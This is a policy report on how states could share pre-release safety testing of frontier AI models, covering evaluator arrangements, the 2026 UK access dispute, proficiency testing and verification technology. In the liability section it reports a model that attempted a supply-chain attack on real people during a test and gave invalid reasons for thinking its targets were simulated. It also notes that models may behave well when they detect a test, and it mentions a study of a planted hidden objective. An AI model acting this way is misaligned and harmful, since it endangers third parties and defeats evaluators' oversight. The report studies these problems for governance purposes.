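The EU has come closest to creating a joint body for frontier models. Its AI Act gives the European Commission sole power to supervise general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. National authorities supervise most of the products that companies build on those models. The EU's budget pays for the AI Office, so a country with a weak authority gets the same supervision of the underlying model as France or Germany.

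The AI Office can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require access to the model through the developer's interface, or deeper access, including to source code. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers do not need the Commission's approval to release a model.

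Two provisions help weak national authorities in particular. If an authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model inside, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information. It can also call on the Act's panel of independent scientists, though it may have to pay a fee. Both provisions would suit the 14 non-testing members, because they will often know more about a local hospital system than about the model that runs it.

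The Act's duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to judge whether it has succeeded. Governments were due to name their national authorities by 2 August 2025, but many missed the date, and some, including Germany, were still working on the necessary laws in early 2026. The delay leaves gaps in the supervision of products, but the AI Office can still supervise models, and this is the strongest argument for a joint body.

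However, the AI Office depends on EU law and on a market that developers want to enter. An agreement among 20 states would have to create its own legal authority, despite American objections to new international bodies. Also, if the joint body missed a danger and approved a model, all 20 members would be exposed.

### Accredited private evaluators: ships

Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register, are private organisations that write technical rules for ships and check that ships meet them. More than 100 governments authorise these societies to inspect ships and issue safety certificates on their behalf, so a small ministry can oversee a large fleet without employing many surveyors. The government remains responsible under the shipping treaties, and the shipowner chooses and pays the society.

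That payment creates a conflict of interest, since an owner who dislikes one society's findings can move to another. The leading societies have agreed rules to stop owners from escaping overdue repairs this way. Insurers also want honest inspections, because they pay for wrecks. Ships sink much less often than they did in the 1990s, although better navigation and port inspections are part of the reason.

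Courts have disagreed about whether a classification society is liable when a ship it certified sinks. The tanker *Erika*, certified by the Italian society RINA, broke up off Brittany in December 1999. French courts convicted RINA over the pollution, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012. When the *Prestige* sank off Spain in 2002, the Spanish government sued the American Bureau of Shipping in New York for about $1 billion and lost, also in 2012.

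Accredited firms could still do some of the testing for an AI agreement. In their review, Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Merlin Stein and others to use private auditors for high-volume tests where risk and sensitivity are low, such as standard question sets that need only an ordinary user's access. Stein's group would leave critical risks to public evaluators with security clearance. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's national accreditation service certify evaluation firms that meet requirements the UK institute helps to write.

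An accredited evaluator should not promise too much, though. A surveyor can certify that a hull meets a known standard, but Scholefield and colleagues note that the UK institute has said evaluations cannot yet certify an AI system as safe. Accreditation also does not give an evaluator the right to see an unreleased model.

### Who gets the model, pays, decides and answers for mistakes

Applied to frontier models, the four arrangements would probably work as follows.

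| Arrangement | Who gets the unreleased model | Who pays | Who decides on release | Who is liable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead state | One national institute | The lead state, or the members that use its results | The host state; other members decide on use at home | The lead state, if the agreement moves liability with the task |
| Several recognised authorities | Two or three national institutes | Their governments, or a levy on developers | The host state; each relying member decides on use at home | Each member for its own decision |
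| Joint body | The body's staff or its appointed experts | Members' contributions, or a levy | The host state, unless members give the body that power | The body, though treaties often grant such bodies immunity |
| Accredited private evaluators | A firm that the developer hires | The developer | The host state, using the firm's report | The firm, within the limits of its contract and national law |

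Liability is the hardest column to fill in because an evaluator can miss a danger or cause damage during the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined the UK institute's incident of July 2026. During a cyber test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (one made through software that other people use) on real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated repeats, the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it told the researchers, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other developers' models, so changing the supplier would not remove the risk.

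People harmed abroad by an evaluator's tests might have nobody to sue, because courts usually give foreign governments immunity for official acts. The agreement could make the evaluator's state pay for any such damage, even if the evaluator was not careless. The 1972 Space Liability Convention already makes launching states pay on this basis for damage their space objects cause on the ground. If an evaluator honestly fails to find a danger, liability for harm after release should stay with the developer, because few institutes would test for 14 other countries if each could claim compensation for a missed danger.

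### How the UK institute lost its access

In autumn 2026, Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's safety testing body, a practical test of what happens when a capable evaluator depends on another country's permission (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Kelly also reports that the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models in June, effectively barring foreign users. In July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

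Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. It gave testing access to American organisations similar to the UK institute but not to the institute itself, which had not missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model before. Anthropic said in its announcement that only certain US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

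On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) linked the request to that week's launches. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day.

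A senior American official gave Politico two reasons why the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers. First, the developers were American companies, and US review had been the policy for every new frontier model. Second, the White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters report, linked the request to White House concern about the cyber risks of increasingly capable models. Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reported that President Trump had also said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

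The security argument has some merit. If a model can find serious flaws in American networks, the US government has good reason to want a few weeks to repair them before anyone else uses the model. That would justify only a short head start, but the White House set no public deadline. The argument is also weaker for models already on sale, although evaluators often receive versions with fewer safeguards than customers do. The UK institute had tested earlier models before release, so the claimed standing policy was either new or had not been enforced against Britain. Trump's complaint about globalist organisations hardly fits an institute that belongs to one allied government.

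On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026) wrote in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* that the change followed private lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Reuters saw signs of a softer American position on AI safety. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

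The usual figure of 17 days without access counts from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. The gap between launch and the reported reversal was 40 days for Mythos 5.1 and 19 days for the models launched on 22 September. Access was restored only after launch, so the UK institute apparently missed the chance to test at least four models before release. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the White House's request became public, though some accounts give that request as the reason. The request may have been made before it was reported, or Anthropic may have acted earlier for reasons of its own.

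Britain was also unusually well placed to recover its access. It is a close American ally, it has what Bloomberg called the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and it had a minister who could argue its case in Washington. Even so, the reported reversal does not prevent another request.

### What Britain's offer is worth

On 30 November, seven weeks after the reversal, Burnham said he was opening up the AI Security Institute's capabilities and expertise to other countries. He also offered the institute's help to developers that want independent evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office announcement does not specify which countries qualify, what they would pay or whether they would see results for unreleased models.

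Even if the US government cut off access again, the UK institute could still train officials to read reports, help other countries write tests in their own languages, and evaluate open-weight models. It also publishes Inspect, a free software framework for running evaluations, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes already use. Such help could be more useful to a ministry with two specialists than another confidential test result.

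The offer is worth much less as a way to obtain pre-release results. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each team has an independent 60% chance of finding a given danger, and that the host's own institute always tests. If the UK institute gets access to a share *a* of the models, the chance that at least one team finds the danger is

1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.6*a*)

The figure is 84% with full access, 72% with access to half the models, and 60% with none, which is the same as relying on the host alone. These figures may overstate the value of the offer, because a host is most likely to withhold the models with the strongest cyber skills, the ones other countries most need tested.

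Sharing the results is also difficult. A developer may let the UK institute test a model only if the findings stay confidential, and some findings would be too dangerous to send to 14 ministries in full. Britain would need written consent from the host state and the developers, covering both access and sharing, to make its offer dependable. A British law that made testing a condition of sale would strengthen Britain's position, but a developer could respond by launching later there.

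### Who tests under two draft treaties

Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which public institutes would do most of the testing. Institutes or other public bodies would evaluate each model above a threshold of training computation. They would do this during development, at intervals they approve, and with access to the model's inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, the member states would have to make the developer pause. Accredited private bodies could check the developer's security and management. An international institution might carry out inspections, mainly to reduce suspicion between states.

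The proposal does not specify which institute's judgement prevails if two disagree, which matters because their access to models will probably be uneven. The review cites Marta Ziosi and others, who expect that some institutes may get the deepest access only to models developed in their own jurisdiction. They therefore say institutes will need to recognise one another's results, and they recommend regional institutes for states without their own. The White House's request, a year and a half later, suggests that they were right about access. But if only the host state's institute can run the most revealing tests, recognising its results means depending on a lead state with the largest conflict of interest.

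*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the main role to the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The upper limit is slightly below what developers used to train several near-frontier models in 2025, so the agreement would prevent the training of new frontier models rather than have them tested before release.

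In the full draft text, inspectors from the United States and China attend each monitored training run, and either government can refuse approval. A technical body can request copies of the model and order a pause, but the two countries are the initial members of its executive council, and each can veto its decisions. The council's members also fund the regular budget.

Having rivals check each other deals with one part of the principal–agent problem, because Chinese and American inspectors have no reason to protect the other country's companies. But they also have little reason to look for dangers that affect only third countries, and both governments might be willing to keep a useful software flaw secret. The 18 other members of the example agreement would rely on two hosts that agree with each other, which is safer than relying on one but gives them little influence.

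Scholefield and colleagues' design is politically closer to existing practice because the institutes already exist. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that there is no political will for their agreement. Both designs need the United States and China to join.

### The choice for the example agreement

Relying on several recognised authorities is the best of the four arrangements for the example agreement. A lead state would be cheaper, but members would have no reliable test results if it lost access to the models or reported dishonestly. A joint body could work well in ten years, if governments create one. Private evaluators can help with routine tests, but they lack the access and security clearance for the most sensitive ones.

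Each model would be tested by the host state's institute and two of the four testing members without a frontier developer. The agreement's secretariat would choose the two by rotation. Each of the six testing members would then do three of the 18 evaluations a year planned earlier. Neither host would have to show its unreleased models to the other, which would make an arrangement that includes both the United States and China a little less improbable.

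The host's institute could start 14 days before the others, which would address the strongest American reason for the September request without giving the host an indefinite veto. If a test required the weights, the visiting teams would work in a secure facility in the host state, so that no copy left the country. Developers would pay a fixed levy per model into a common fund, from which the secretariat would pay the evaluators. Unlike a shipowner, a developer could not choose a more lenient inspector.

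The three teams would send their findings to all 20 members at the same time, with the most dangerous technical details removed. The host would decide whether the developer could release the model, and every other member would decide whether people could use it in its own country. If the host's institute stays silent to protect a company, the chance that somebody reports a given danger falls only from 94% to 84%, assuming, as before, that the teams are independent.

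Members also need a rule for conflicting reports. Suppose each team wrongly reports a serious danger in 5% of safe models. If a ministry acts on any single warning, it catches 94% of dangers but restricts about 14% of safe models, or nearly one a year if almost all of the year's six models are safe. If it waits for two warnings out of three, it restricts fewer than 1% of safe models but catches only 65% of dangers. The emergency power described earlier allows a compromise. One warning would trigger a temporary restriction of up to 90 days, during which the three teams would compare their work. A longer restriction would need a second team's agreement or a published national reason.

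This choice depends on outside teams getting access. If a host withheld two models in a year for longer than the 14-day head start, or refused to put the outside teams' access into law, the arrangement would amount to the host testing its own companies. The other 18 members should then set up a joint testing body and require companies to give it access as a condition of selling in any of their markets, much as the EU has begun to do. They might see models later than they wanted, but they would have some leverage.

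A large increase in the number of models would also change the answer. At 30 frontier models a year, the six testing members would face 90 evaluations, or 15 each, and accredited firms would have to take over most routine tests. If two of the four testing members without a developer lost their funding, the remaining two would have to evaluate every model, and pooling their specialists in a joint body would make more sense.

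Finally, three teams are worth the expense only if they make different mistakes. They may not, especially if they use the same software, share test tasks and hire people with the same training. If later incidents showed that all three had usually missed the same dangers, one well-funded joint team would protect members nearly as well for about a third of the cost.

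## Checking results that a member cannot reproduce

Officials in each of the 14 non-testing members will receive three teams' reports on every frontier model and must decide whether people in their country may use it. Although these officials cannot repeat the tests, they can learn a good deal about the evaluators, including how often the evaluators catch a danger and whether they would report bad news about the model in question.

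### What a clean report is worth

Suppose that 10% of new frontier models are dangerous. An evaluator flags 80% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. (These rates are again invented. This evaluator finds more dangers than the teams in the earlier examples, and raises more false alarms.) If a ministry receives a clean report, meaning one that warns of no serious danger, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is dangerous anyway:

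(0.10 × 0.20) / (0.10 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.90) ≈ 2.4%

Among 1,000 models, 100 would be dangerous and 900 safe. The evaluator would clear 20 of the dangerous models and 810 of the safe ones, so about 2.4% of the 830 cleared models would be dangerous.

Now suppose that the evaluator hides half its adverse findings, perhaps to protect a company in its own country, as in the principal–agent problem described earlier. It clears 60 dangerous models and 855 safe ones, so a model with a clean report has a 60 in 915 chance of being dangerous, or about 6.6%. The ministry cannot tell from the text of a clean report whether the evaluator hid findings.

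An evaluator's warnings remain just as reliable if it suppresses some of them at random. If an honest evaluator flags 80 dangerous models and 90 safe ones, a flagged model has a 47% chance of being dangerous. If the evaluator then suppresses half of its warnings at random, 47% of the rest are still correct. A ministry can therefore trust a host state's warning about its own company's model about as much as it would trust an honest evaluator's warning.

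The problem is reversed when a rival state does the testing, because it may report dangers that don't exist. If its institute invents a danger in half the models it would honestly have cleared, only about 15% of its warnings are right, but a model it clears still has a 2.4% chance of being dangerous. Ministries should therefore ask who would have preferred the opposite result.

If a second, honest and independent evaluator also clears the model, the risk falls from 6.6% to about 1.5%. The second evaluator clears only 12 of the 60 dangerous models that got past the first, and about 770 of the 855 safe ones. How much a second report helps depends heavily on how independent the second evaluator is. In each row below, the first evaluator hides half its adverse findings.

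| Second evaluator | Risk after two clean reports |
|---|---|
| Honest, with independent methods | 1.5% |
| Honest, but half the dangers that each evaluator would miss are invisible to both | 2.0% |
| Honest, with the same methods and errors as the first | 2.4% |
| Independent methods, but also hides half its adverse findings | 4.2% |
| Same methods and errors, and hides the same findings | 6.6% |

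If a second, honest evaluator uses the same methods as the first, it will reveal findings that the first one hid but miss any problems those methods cannot detect. A ministry therefore needs evaluators with different interests, so that they are less likely to hide the same findings, and different methods, so that they are less likely to miss the same problems. However, allied governments may share interests, and a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test could mislead every institute.

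A ministry still needs common methods to compare two scores, as the joint exercises showed. The agreement could have all three teams run the same tests, then require each outside team to write some of its own tasks without seeing anyone else's.

The case of Claude Mythos shows what a second evaluator can add. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, the UK institute was the only non-American evaluator with access to the model. Within a week, the institute warned publicly that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. This gave other governments an assessment that came from neither Anthropic nor a classified American source.

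### Proficiency tests and split samples at the OPCW

A ministry also needs evidence for figures like the 80% detection rate. Chemists get such evidence by giving laboratories samples whose contents the test organisers already know. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, sends samples from inspections and investigations to national laboratories that have passed its tests. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 such laboratories in 24 countries, none in Africa, so most members rely on analyses that they cannot repeat.

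To qualify, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and must have taken at least three of the last five official proficiency tests, scoring three As, or two As and a B, in its latest three. The organisers can draw on a practically unlimited range of relevant chemicals, so a laboratory cannot prepare by memorising a list. One laboratory prepares the samples and another helps to mark the answers. In the 58th test, a South Korean laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one helped with the marking, while 25 others took part as regular participants and five on trial, according to the OPCW (2026).

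Four of the 29 laboratories were suspended in March 2026, presumably those in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only ones with a C or D in the published grades for 2023 to 2025. The OPCW stops sending real samples to a suspended laboratory, though it can still do other work. A laboratory in Japan, a rich country with plenty of good chemists, got two Cs in a row, which suggests that the exam is rigorous. American, Russian, Chinese and Iranian laboratories all take it, so rivals can accept a common test of competence without trusting each other much.

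The OPCW's handling of real samples helps guard against dishonesty as well as lack of skill. After the nerve agent poisonings in Salisbury in March 2018, Britain asked it to identify the chemical independently. OPCW's *Update by the Director-General to the Executive Council at its Fifty-Seventh Meeting* (2018) reports that the OPCW's own team collected samples from the sites and from three patients, sealed them, and divided them in front of a British expert, who received a share of each. Two designated laboratories analysed the environmental samples and two others analysed the biomedical ones. The OPCW did not tell member states which laboratories it had chosen, so governments could not easily tell which ones to pressure.

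The laboratories confirmed Britain's identification. OPCW's *Salisbury incident* reports that two designated laboratories found the same chemical after a second poisoning that June, in nearby Amesbury. The analyses did not establish who had used the chemical, and Russia continued to deny responsibility. Russia's foreign minister said that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different agent, BZ. The OPCW replied that the BZ came from a control sample, which it had prepared and sent with the real ones to check the laboratory's work. The episode shows that a partial leak can mislead, and that the OPCW tests its laboratories during real cases.

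For AI evaluators, the equivalent of a prepared sample is a model with a dangerous trait planted in it. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model text and read its replies, failed. An assessor should therefore give evaluators the same access in a proficiency test as they will have in real work.

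Such a test needs many cases. With a pass mark of seven planted dangers out of ten, an evaluator that finds 80% of dangers passes 88% of the time, but one that finds half passes 17% of the time. With a pass mark of 14 out of 20, those figures are 91% and 6%. Preparing 20 convincing models is expensive, so the secretariat could give each institute five every six months and judge it on two years of results.

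A proficiency test measures skill much better than honesty, because an institute that would hide a flaw in its own country's product has no reason to hide one in a practice model. The secretariat could also use a control sample, giving each team two versions of a new model under code names, one with a planted danger, without saying which was the release candidate. Concealing findings would then be riskier, because the evaluator could not be sure which ones the secretariat already knew about. Testing both versions would nearly double the work, so this method might suit one or two of the year's six models. The developer would also have to help alter the model and keep the secret.

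### Reports that others can check

Evaluators can also mislead by running ten tests and reporting only the eight that went well. Drug companies did something similar with antidepressant trials. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the published trials with all the trials that companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). About 94% of the published trials appeared positive, but only 51% of all registered trials were positive by the FDA's own analysis.

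An evaluator can make it harder to drop a planned test unnoticed by depositing its plan with the secretariat before it receives the model. The plan would list the threats, the number of tasks, the number of attempts and the score that would count as a warning. To keep the tasks secret, the evaluator could deposit only a digital fingerprint of them, which is a short number, computed from the task file, that changes if anyone alters the file. A reader could then see that a planned test was missing from the final report, even without knowing the questions.

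*Best Practice*, which members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) completed in July 2026, is a reasonable basis for the rest of the report. It recommends that evaluators always score answers the same way for every model, though the instructions given to the models may differ when the aim is to draw out each one's best performance. Evaluators should use most of the tasks to tune their set-up and keep perhaps 20% to 30% aside for the final score.

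Evaluators should also keep the full output of the model and any automated judge, and record the model version, provider, software version, settings and whether safeguards were on. The document calls for margins of error and for checking automated judges against human ones. If a model's output mentions that it is being tested, evaluators should report that, although the absence of such a remark does not prove that the model failed to recognize the test. With this information, a ministry could at least tell whether two reports describe the same model under similar conditions.

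However, the document covers much less than an agreement needs. It applies to automated tests, mostly of capability, using existing questions. It leaves out tests of safeguards, AI agents and a model's tendencies, studies of whether a model helps people do something dangerous, and the interpretation of results. The network plans further guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

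It advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large differences. This is a sensible way to catch a model running with a fault, but it could weaken the evaluators' independence, because a team that adjusts its set-up until the scores match will tend to reproduce the developer's errors. The agreement could require evaluators to file their first score before they look at the developer's, and to explain any later change.

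Someone still has to compare the report with the records, and an official seconded from a non-testing member could do it. The official would work inside the evaluating institute for a year, read the raw records and attend the meetings where staff decide what to publish. If this cut the hidden share of findings from half to a tenth, the risk after a single clean report would fall from 6.6% to about 3.3% without another test.

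A seconded official would need a security clearance from the host, which could refuse anyone it found inconvenient. After a year among friendly colleagues, the official might also be reluctant to accuse them. Two officials from different countries would be safer than one, and each should be able to attach a dissent that the institute cannot edit. Staff of the institute or the developer may know more than any visitor. The version of the Paris Declaration published by the Government of the Netherlands commits policymakers to offering whistleblowers confidential channels for concerns about systemic risks.

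### The same data for every member

Members could also receive the underlying data and judge it themselves, as states do in nuclear test monitoring. The body preparing for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBTO) runs a network that will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories when complete (CTBTO, 2023). The stations detect seismic waves, sound in the air and oceans, and radioactive material. According to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*, more than 300 facilities send their data to Vienna, where staff analyse the data and send both the raw data and their analysis to member states. Every signatory has a right to all of it, and each government makes the final judgement about a suspicious event.

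After North Korea's nuclear test of 25 May 2009, the CTBTO sent signatories the time, place, depth and magnitude of the event at 02:24 GMT, about an hour and a half after the explosion. It updated the figures within two hours and again within four, and briefed governments that morning, according to its statement in Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*. Its network never detected radioactive gas from the test, which would have been the clearest proof that the explosion was nuclear. Governments had to decide for themselves whether the seismic evidence and North Korea's announcement were enough, and most concluded that they were.

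*Putting the CTBT into practice* adds that states run national data centres to examine events that concern them, and that a state with serious concerns may request an on-site inspection. These inspections cannot take place until the treaty is in force, which still requires ratification by the United States and China, among others. The monitoring network has nevertheless operated for more than two decades, so members of an AI agreement might be able to start sharing data before every important state has ratified it.

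AI evaluation differs from seismic monitoring in how the data are collected. A seismic station can detect an explosion in another country without permission, but nobody can evaluate an unreleased model from across a border. Members would therefore receive only the data that a host state or developer had allowed evaluators to produce. Giving every member the same data prevents the secretariat from telling different governments different things, but it cannot provide results from a test that the host never allowed.

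### Sharing evidence without sharing secrets

A serious objection to everything above is that evidence detailed enough to convince a sceptical ministry may also help an attacker or a competitor. The records of a biological evaluation might contain usable instructions, and those of a cyber evaluation might describe flaws that nobody has repaired. A seismic reading, by contrast, does not teach anyone how to build a bomb. *Position* (2025) describes the commercial side of this objection as a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer wants to protect its weights, which are very expensive to produce, and the evaluator wants to keep its questions secret.

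The risk of a leak grows with the number of governments that receive a document. If each has a 2% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 6% with three recipients and 33% with all 20 members. Sending everyone the full records therefore seems reckless, although this calculation assumes that governments leak independently.

A ministry can make its decision without the dangerous details, though. It needs the score, the margin of error, the model version and some reason to trust the people who did read the details. In a paper that UK AISI summarises, the Canadian institute recommends being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods while withholding sensitive biological, chemical and cyber material and techniques for defeating safeguards. The OPCW did much the same after the Salisbury poisoning. Its public summary confirmed Britain's finding, but only the full report,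 which went to governments, gave the chemical's name and structure.

In the example agreement, the summary sent to all 20 members could include the deposited plan, scores, uncertainty and recommendations. A panel of perhaps three cleared specialists, at least two of them from non-testing members, would read the full records at the evaluators' facility and state whether the summary was fair. But if 20 governments learn from the summary that a particular model can help with a difficult step in making a weapon, criminals who hear of it will know which model to steal or trick. Members might have to accept a vaguer warning for a few weeks while the developer fixes the problem.

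### Proving that a stated test ran on a stated model

The objection would be much weaker if software could prove a test result without revealing the model or the questions. Such a proof would also guard against a developer submitting a weaker model for testing than the one it planned to sell.

The most developed method uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. The chip uses a secret key to sign a record of exactly what software it loaded. In the design described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), the developer loads an encrypted model into the enclave and the evaluator loads encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record with the score and the fingerprints of both the model and the test. A customer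 can later check that a reply came from the model that received that score.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this on a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a frontier model, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. It worked, but the enclave produced fewer than two tokens (short pieces of text) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. It also cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. They expected an enclave on a suitable graphics processor to cut the overhead to as little as five times.

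*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's August 2026 test of a commercial Gemini Flash-Lite model, in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. The evaluators were AVERI, a research institute, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. Anthropic and the UK institute had tried the method in 2024, but only with an old public model and public questions.

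*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes the procedure. One party rents the enclave, which lets that party switch it off but gives it no other privilege. The enclave produces a signed fingerprint of its software so the parties can check what is running. Each party then uploads its material, with parts of the code blacked out if necessary, and both review and approve the code.

This is impressive progress, and Singapore's involvement shows that a public institute outside a host state can use the method. But Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is a small model that was already on sale, and the enclave ran in Google's cloud. If a secret frontier model were tested the same way, evaluators would be trusting the developer's parent company not to interfere with the hardware.

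Model size is becoming less of a problem for enclaves. NVIDIA says its newer systems can run a protected workload across up to eight graphics processors. But *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, reports that current systems are typically impractical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It also warns that enclaves offer limited protection against someone who can physically tamper with the chips.

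Ordinary software faults matter too. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues in a system that uses AMD and NVIDIA enclaves to process private messages, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass the privacy guarantees.

A government can attack such systems with far more money and physical access than an ordinary criminal. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring, verifying and controlling models in use. Fifteen had some commercial technology behind them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the model itself, which is the state a suspicious member would want to check. The leading enclave makers are also American, so their certificates might not reassure China about an American model. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several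 makers' enclaves, but a flaw in any one of them could then leak the model.

A different approach replaces trusted chips with zero-knowledge proofs, in which a developer proves a statement about a secret without revealing it. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the developer commits to a fixed set of weights before the auditor chooses the test passages, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves how well the hidden model predicts those passages. For the operations the paper covered, producing a proof took 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, and checking one took less than half a second. That is fast enough to be interesting, but predicting short passages is a much simpler task than attacking a practice network for several hours.

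The table combines these findings with the methods in Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

| Method | What works in late 2026 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Confidential tests of smaller models with a cooperative developer | The largest models, and states that control the hardware |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Limited checks on models of up to 13 billion parameters | Long tasks and frontier models |
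| Repeating a sample of the computation elsewhere | Prototypes | Needs a trusted second computer; outputs can vary between identical runs |
| Power and other physical sensors | Early experiments | Show roughly what kind of work ran, but not whether a model passed a test |
| Inspectors on site | Usable now | Needs the host's permission and a lot of staff |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Usable now | Nobody knows how often insiders would speak up |

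Site visits can provide much of the verification for the next few years. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often replace technical proof that is not ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now, but rates audits designed to catch active deception at the highest level of assurance as not yet feasible. In the example agreement, outside evaluators already work in a secure facility in the host state when a test requires the weights. They could record the fingerprint of the weights there, on equipment that both sides had examined, then visit the company's data centre after release to check that it was running the same file.

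Even a perfect proof would not show that the test was good. An enclave would have issued a valid certificate for the faulty hacking task in the third joint exercise. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, and that evaluating frontier models would therefore remain difficult even if the security problems were solved.

### Acting on doubt: the Boeing 737 MAX

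A member will sometimes have reason to doubt an approval before anyone can prove it wrong. Aviation authorities faced this in March 2019. A Boeing 737 MAX had crashed off Indonesia the previous October, and another crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft, and authorities elsewhere had largely relied on its work.

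China grounded the aircraft on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed on 12 March, while the FAA still said it saw no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing new evidence from the crash site and satellite data. The foreign authorities had acted without repeating the American certification. They judged that two similar crashes of a new aircraft within five months were enough reason to stop flights until someone explained them.

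The FAA's certification of the 737 MAX was weaker than foreign authorities had assumed. In October 2019, an international panel convened by the FAA, with members from nine other aviation authorities, reported that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to assess it properly. The FAA had delegated much of the detailed work to Boeing, and foreign authorities had relied on the FAA. A ministry that relies on tests by three AI institutes could be in the same position if all three based their tests on a developer's incomplete description of its model.

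The larger authorities then reviewed the modified aircraft themselves. The FAA cleared it in November 2020. The European agency examined the flight controls more broadly and ran its own test flights before approving it in January 2021. Europe and Canada also let pilots disconnect a false stall warning that could distract them, which the FAA did not. Most smaller authorities could not do comparable work, but by then they had more than one detailed assessment to consult.

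China was the first major authority to ground the aircraft, and it did not approve the changes until December 2021. Some observers suspected that its trade dispute with the United States contributed to the delay. If so, a rival with other motives still gave a correct early warning, so ministries should investigate such warnings but not adopt them automatically.

Two crashes gave authorities a clear reason to act. A model that helped someone plan an attack may leave no comparable sign, so ministries would depend more on incident reports and insiders. The case also suggests that the example agreement's 90-day emergency restriction could be too short for a serious dispute. A 90-day restriction that began with the American grounding would have expired in June 2019, about 17 months before even the FAA was satisfied. The agreement should therefore let a member extend its restriction during an independent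 review, provided that the member publishes its reasons and the review has a deadline.

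## Building members' own capacity

The example agreement gives its 14 non-testing members three years to learn to judge evaluation reports, and some will probably miss the deadline. How the other members should respond depends on why governments fail to keep agreements. Scholars of international law and politics have disputed the reasons since the early 1990s.

### Unable or unwilling

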